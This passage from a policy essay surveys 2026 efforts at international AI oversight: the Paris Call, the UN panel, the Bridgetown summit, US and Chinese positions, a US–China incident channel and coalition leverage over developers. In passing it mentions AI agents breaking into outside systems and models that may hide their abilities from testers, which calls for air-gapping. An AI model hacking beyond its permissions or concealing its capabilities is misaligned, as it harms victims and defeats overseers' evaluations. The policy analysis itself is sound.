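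The most original idea in the Call is to have the institution convene states when an AI model crosses a capability threshold. This would give governments a fixed occasion to talk before something went wrong. But if Acme, the invented company from earlier, finds in a private test that its model has crossed the threshold, it may prefer not to set off an international meeting about its product. Without access to Acme's tests, the institution would have to rely on Acme or the American government to report the result.

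Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and laws against hacking. He says the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the irresponsible behaviour. He is right that governments don't need a treaty to prosecute hacking. But prosecution mostly comes after the damage, and his argument relies on the American government wanting to prosecute.

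### Narrower bodies

The scientists' proposal covers the stage at which the 2026 break-ins happened. According to CNA, they want developers to keep new frontier models air-gapped (cut off from all outside networks) at first. The body they propose would publish its register of incidents, though not necessarily at once. The signatories, who come from 34 countries, want developers to adopt strict containment immediately while governments work out a more formal system.

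An air gap is also much easier to check than a model's abilities, which the model may be able to hide. Inspectors can look for cables and wireless equipment, and try to reach the outside world from inside the test network. But developers also need to know how an agent behaves on the real internet, where many customers will use it. A standard would therefore have to specify when a model may leave isolation and who decides. Letting an international body decide would give it real power over a company, so governments would probably argue most about that choice.

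Komaitis models his proposal on the internet, which no single organisation runs. One body develops technical standards, regional registries hand out addresses, and another organisation coordinates domain names. After the Morris worm, an early piece of self-spreading software, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, engineers set up a centre to coordinate the response to such attacks. Many similar teams followed in companies and countries, and in 1990 they formed a forum to exchange information. He wants AI institutes to grow in the same way, with common methods so that an evaluation in London is comparable with one in Nairobi.

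His strongest point is that local institutes can find problems that a distant inspectorate would miss, such as a model that gives dangerous medical advice only in Swahili. But poorer countries have very little capacity to build on. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Gill, as reported by HeadTopics.

The internet comparison is less convincing for unreleased models. A response team could study the Morris worm because it had infected the team's own computers, but an institute in Nairobi cannot study a model that exists only on a server in California. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and that institutes would need controlled access to models. The British institute's experience in September shows how easily the US government can interrupt that access. Without it, his network would still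 be useful because its members could test every model on the market, but they could start only after release.

### What governments have agreed

By early December 2026, governments have agreed to study AI and to keep talking about it.

The UN scientific panel has the broadest support. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February by 117 votes to 2, according to InfoCom's *Ο ΟΗΕ διορίζει σαράντα διεθνείς επιστήμονες για την AI* (2026). China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel closely resembles the expert commission that Ho and colleagues proposed. It can assess evidence and publish an annual report, but it can't make a company hand over test results.

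The UN also held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Donmez's *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (2026) reports that representatives of 170 countries took part. António Guterres later said that 111 countries had never joined a discussion about AI before. Before the meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments seem more worried about missing out on AI than about who supervises it, so winning their votes for an inspectorate will probably require offering them something else too.

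On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI belongs on the Council's agenda because it spreads expertise that can help people make weapons. Dario Amodei asked for systems that would let states assess frontier AI and verify agreements about it. Sam Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He also asked for common standards and fast incident reporting. Someone would still have to judge a company's evidence, but the meeting was a briefing and no one was assigned that role.

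### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, mostly by video. They produced a declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which states an urgent need for "tangible and immediate results" in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The first of its three main commitments is to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Macron summarised the priorities as independent and public evaluation, better sharing of warnings after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers.

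Six countries signed that day: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, the victim of July's break-in. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. Only three of the nine developers graded by the Future of Life Institute signed.

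The list has grown since then. Before the summit in Barbados later that month, Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers. At the summit, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. One more state and one more developer may have signed between the two counts.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration is too weak to be effective. Stanciuc notes that the companies promise shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. This is a serious weakness, because without an agreed rule for when a company must use its shutdown switch, the company decides for itself. The Paris Call improves on the White House accord in one respect, since governments signed it alongside the companies and are supposed to help write the common framework. If they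 finish it, national regulators could make it compulsory.

### The Bridgetown appeal

Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to develop, "within the next year", a multilateral framework for AI risk management "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that lack the means to apply it.

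Gill described something looser than an inspectorate. In an interview in Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, he said it would be "not uniform global regulation", because countries would make different choices within a common structure. He hoped for comparable evaluations and shared lessons from serious incidents and near misses. He also wanted "independently verifiable" safeguards but did not say who would verify them.

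Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* calls the outcome a political appeal and finds no evidence that Washington or Beijing had promised anything. Guterres also wants about $3 billion to start a fund that would help countries build their AI capacity, but no donors have been named. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue both plans.

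A General Assembly meeting set for 15 December may give governments a chance to respond. The second Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and a Swiss summit on AI is due in June. Britain will host the G20 summit in Manchester that December, after Guterres's deadline.

| What governments did in 2026 | United States | China | Does anyone verify anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved the UN scientific panel (February) | Voted against | Voted for | No, the panel reviews evidence |
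| Held the Global Dialogue (July) | Critical of it | Favours UN-led talks | No |
| Issued the Call for Control (21 September) | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | No, signatories want to explore it |
| Met in the Security Council (23 September) | Warned against global governance | Wanted stronger regulation | No |
| Agreed on a US–China dialogue and incident channel (24 September) | Party | Party | No |
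| Signed the Paris Call (9 November) | Took part, did not sign | Did not sign | Not yet, signatories plan a common evaluation framework |
| Heard the Bridgetown appeal (23 November) | No known commitment | No known commitment | No, Guterres asked for oversight |

### What the United States says

The Trump administration has consistently opposed a global body. At a summit in New Delhi in February, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." TAG24's *US "totally" rejects global governance of AI, says Trump tech adviser* also reports his arguments that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy, and that central control in the name of safety could lead to tyranny.

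In September, Trump said of AI at the UN General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wants governments to build their own expertise and share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Trump's remark about "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen in November was consistent with these earlier statements.

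This leaves a little room for cooperation. Kratsios objects to a central authority, and Komaitis's network wouldn't have one. Both men also think countries should develop their own experts. They would probably disagree about access to unreleased models, since a network of foreign institutes needs it and the White House wants American authorities to test those models first.

A new president could take a different view. But a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, 67 if all 100 vote, so the Democrats' victory in November is not enough on its own. A president can sometimes join an international agreement without the Senate, but the next president can then leave it just as easily, as happened with the Paris climate agreement.

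### What China says

In public, China is much more favorable to international rules. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. After President Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington on 24 September, the Chinese government said that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

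China does not offer in any of these statements to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. It also gives up little by supporting the UN while the United States blocks anything stronger. If the United States changed its position, China would have to decide whether to accept inspections, and might ask for looser American controls on chip exports in return. China's vote for a scientific panel is weak evidence of whether it would accept them.

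The two governments also want different kinds of institution. The United States is willing to deal with China directly but rejects a global authority, whereas China prefers the UN, where many developing countries support it. Each wants to lead, so OpenAI's American-led body would suit the United States better, and a UN agency would suit China better. Both have accepted a private channel between themselves, which commits them to much less than any of the bodies above would.

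### What the EU and the middle powers say

The EU supports an international institution while defending its own law. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call, while Virkkunen considers the AI Act sufficient. The two positions are compatible if the EU sees the new institution as a way to spread its existing rules. Macron told the General Assembly that "we must build the capacity to audit these models" instead of depending on a few private companies. He also said that France intends to compete to develop frontier AI.

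The middle powers, countries with some influence but few or no frontier developers, want cooperation for different reasons. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained Singapore's signature by saying that "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation" (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil said that failing to address regulation of big technology companies and AI would be "an unforgivable historical omission". President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea spoke mainly about sharing the benefits, and wants his country to host a global AI hub.

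Mottley thinks a laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. She also thinks her government should buy a model only if it can cut the model off in an emergency. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

These governments would probably agree on incident reports and common tests. They might not agree to limit training, since France and South Korea want to build their own powerful models.

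### A channel for accidents

The Trump–Xi meeting produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the American account. The channel is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps each side understand the other's actions and so reduces the chance of an accidental conflict. War on the Rocks (2026) explains that this is not arms control, because the two countries have not agreed to limit anything and have no way to verify or enforce limits.

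The United States and the Soviet Union took many such steps. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misunderstandings. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships. The hotline later led to centres for exchanging nuclear information, which the United States and Russia extended to cyber incidents in 2013. These steps did not limit the number of warheads, but they were useful while each country had thousands aimed at the other.

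A similar channel could help if, for example, an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company's computers. Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the American government. A quick message saying that it was an accident could prevent retaliation, if Beijing believed the message.

That depends on how often Washington would lie. Suppose Beijing initially thinks a deliberate attack and an accident are equally likely. It expects Washington to report every accident, and to send a false report after a deliberate attack with probability *f*. After receiving a report, Beijing should put the chance of a deliberate attack at

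*f* ÷ (1 + *f*)

If *f* is 10%, the chance falls from 50% to about 9%. If *f* is 90%, it falls only to 47%, so the message is almost useless. Verification could make the message more believable, because an agent's logs would be harder to fake than a phone call. But the two governments would first have to agree to share such evidence.

A government also can't use the channel to share information it doesn't have, so the channel works best if each country has a strong reporting law.

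War on the Rocks argues that the two countries are unlikely to go further soon because cheating on an AI agreement would be hard to detect, each side would have to reveal abilities it prefers to hide, and neither knows yet how much military advantage AI will bring. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, so the great powers are not inclined to accept new limits. But confidence-building also has weaknesses. Talks can become a substitute for results, and countries can stop cooperating, as Russia did in 2023 when, after invading Ukraine, it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

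### Can a coalition act without them?

The hardest objection to answer is that a body without the United States and China would monitor almost none of the important AI developers. The Call's 32 signatory states could create an agency next year, but it could be refused entry to nearly every laboratory it wanted to inspect.

Supporters can reply that a coalition can influence a company without entering its laboratories. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the UN General Assembly, argued more generally in July that governments need not wait until all 193 UN members agree.

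Market access is the most direct way to do this. Macron wants to make agreement to the Paris Call's principles a condition for selling AI in a country. Suppose Acme earns $2 million a year in profit in Barbados, and an independent test of its models would cost $50 million a year. If only Barbados demands the test, Acme will leave. If 32 countries where Acme earns a total of $3 billion in profit demand the same test and accept the same result, Acme will pay for it. Each country that joins increases the profit Acme would lose by refusing, without increasing the cost of the test.

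This works only while complying costs Acme less than the $3 billion. If the coalition told Acme to stop training its next model, at a cost of $10 billion, Acme would give up the $3 billion instead. The coalition could therefore use market access to get tests, incident reports and perhaps Mottley's emergency switch, but probably not a pause. Its members would also have to be willing to lose Acme's products, and to face the American government if it took Acme's side.

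The coalition has less control over the supply of chips than its membership suggests. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, signed both Calls, but the United States is building its own supply-chain coalition, Pax Silica. More than 30 governments and economies attended a Pax Silica summit in June, where an American official described it as "Not another international bureaucracy", according to ANI's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods*. Australia and Singapore belong to Pax Silica and also signed the Call. They would be unlikely to join a chip boycott against the United States, which leads Pax Silica. The United States is also paying $50 million for a Pax Silica system to check cargo and speed up trusted shipments. If the system kept good records of where chips went, it could one day help a chip registry, though Washington would decide who saw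 the records.

Shared testing needs the least cooperation from the United States and China. Any institute can test a model that is on sale, and it can study an open-weight model from China on its own computers without asking the developer. If a dozen institutes divided the work and published comparable results, customers and regulators would know more than they do now, and a developer would find it harder to dismiss a bad result that several countries had reproduced. But the institutes would miss models that companies use only internally.

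The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a precedent for starting without the strongest states. The United States, China and Russia never joined, yet legal trade in these weapons almost stopped. However, dozens of countries had made mines, so a treaty without those three could still remove many producers. The treaty also lost members when they felt threatened. Finland, which helped to start the Call, left the landmine treaty in January 2026 because of the danger from Russia.

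A coalition would be stronger if Britain joined. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British law could give inspectors access to its offices and staff there, although its American parent company could move sensitive work elsewhere.
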